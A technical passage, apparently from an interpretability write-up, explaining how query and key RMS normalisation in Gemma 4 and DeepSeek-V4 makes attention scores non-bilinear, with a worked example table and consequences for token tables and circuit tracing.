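Gemma 4 and *DeepSeek-V4* also normalise queries and keys, which makes scores harder to read at every offset, including zero. Both models divide each query q by its root mean square, rms(q) = |q|/√d_h, then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and do the same for keys. *DeepSeek-V4* uses this step to keep scores from growing out of control during training. With 128 coordinates and all gains equal to one, no score can exceed 11.3 after the usual division by √d_h.

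The gains are harmless if they come before the rotation, as they do in *Does the Mixer Matter?*. Multiplying a coordinate by a constant is the same as multiplying its row of weights, so a researcher can fold the gains into W_Q and W_K. Call the results Ŵ_Q and Ŵ_K. The score is then

xᵀ Ŵ_Qᵀ R(−Δ) Ŵ_K y / (rms(W_Q x) × rms(W_K y)).

Gains applied after the rotation would not fold in this way. The score would also depend on absolute position unless both coordinates of a block had the same gain. The division gives the same result before or after the rotation, because rotation preserves length.

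The numerator is an ordinary bilinear form with its own M(Δ). The denominator doesn't change with the offset, but it depends on x and y, so the score as a whole is no longer bilinear. Take a head with two coordinates, the query (1, 0) and all gains equal to one, and for simplicity divide by length rather than by root mean square:

| Key | Score without normalisation | Score with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
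| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 |

The last key is the sum of the two above it. Without normalisation, its score is the sum of theirs, but with normalisation, the part of the key that is orthogonal to the query lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. The ranking also changes, since the key (3, 4) scores higher than (2, 0) in the first column but lower in the second. A token table computed from Ŵ_Qᵀ Ŵ_K can therefore put the wrong token first, even for a head that never rotates, although the sign of each score is still correct. Dividing by the query's length is less of a problem because it rescales all of that query's scores by the same factor, which preserves their order.

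In Gemma 4's global layers, dividing each key by its length weakens the separation between fixed and rotating coordinates. The length is computed over all 512 coordinates, so a key with large rotating coordinates gets a smaller score from its fixed ones.

Circuit tracing also needs an adjustment, because it splits a score into contributions from earlier components. If one runs the model on a given prompt, records the lengths and treats them as constants, the contributions add up exactly to the score. But they don't predict the effect of removing a component, since that would also change the lengths.
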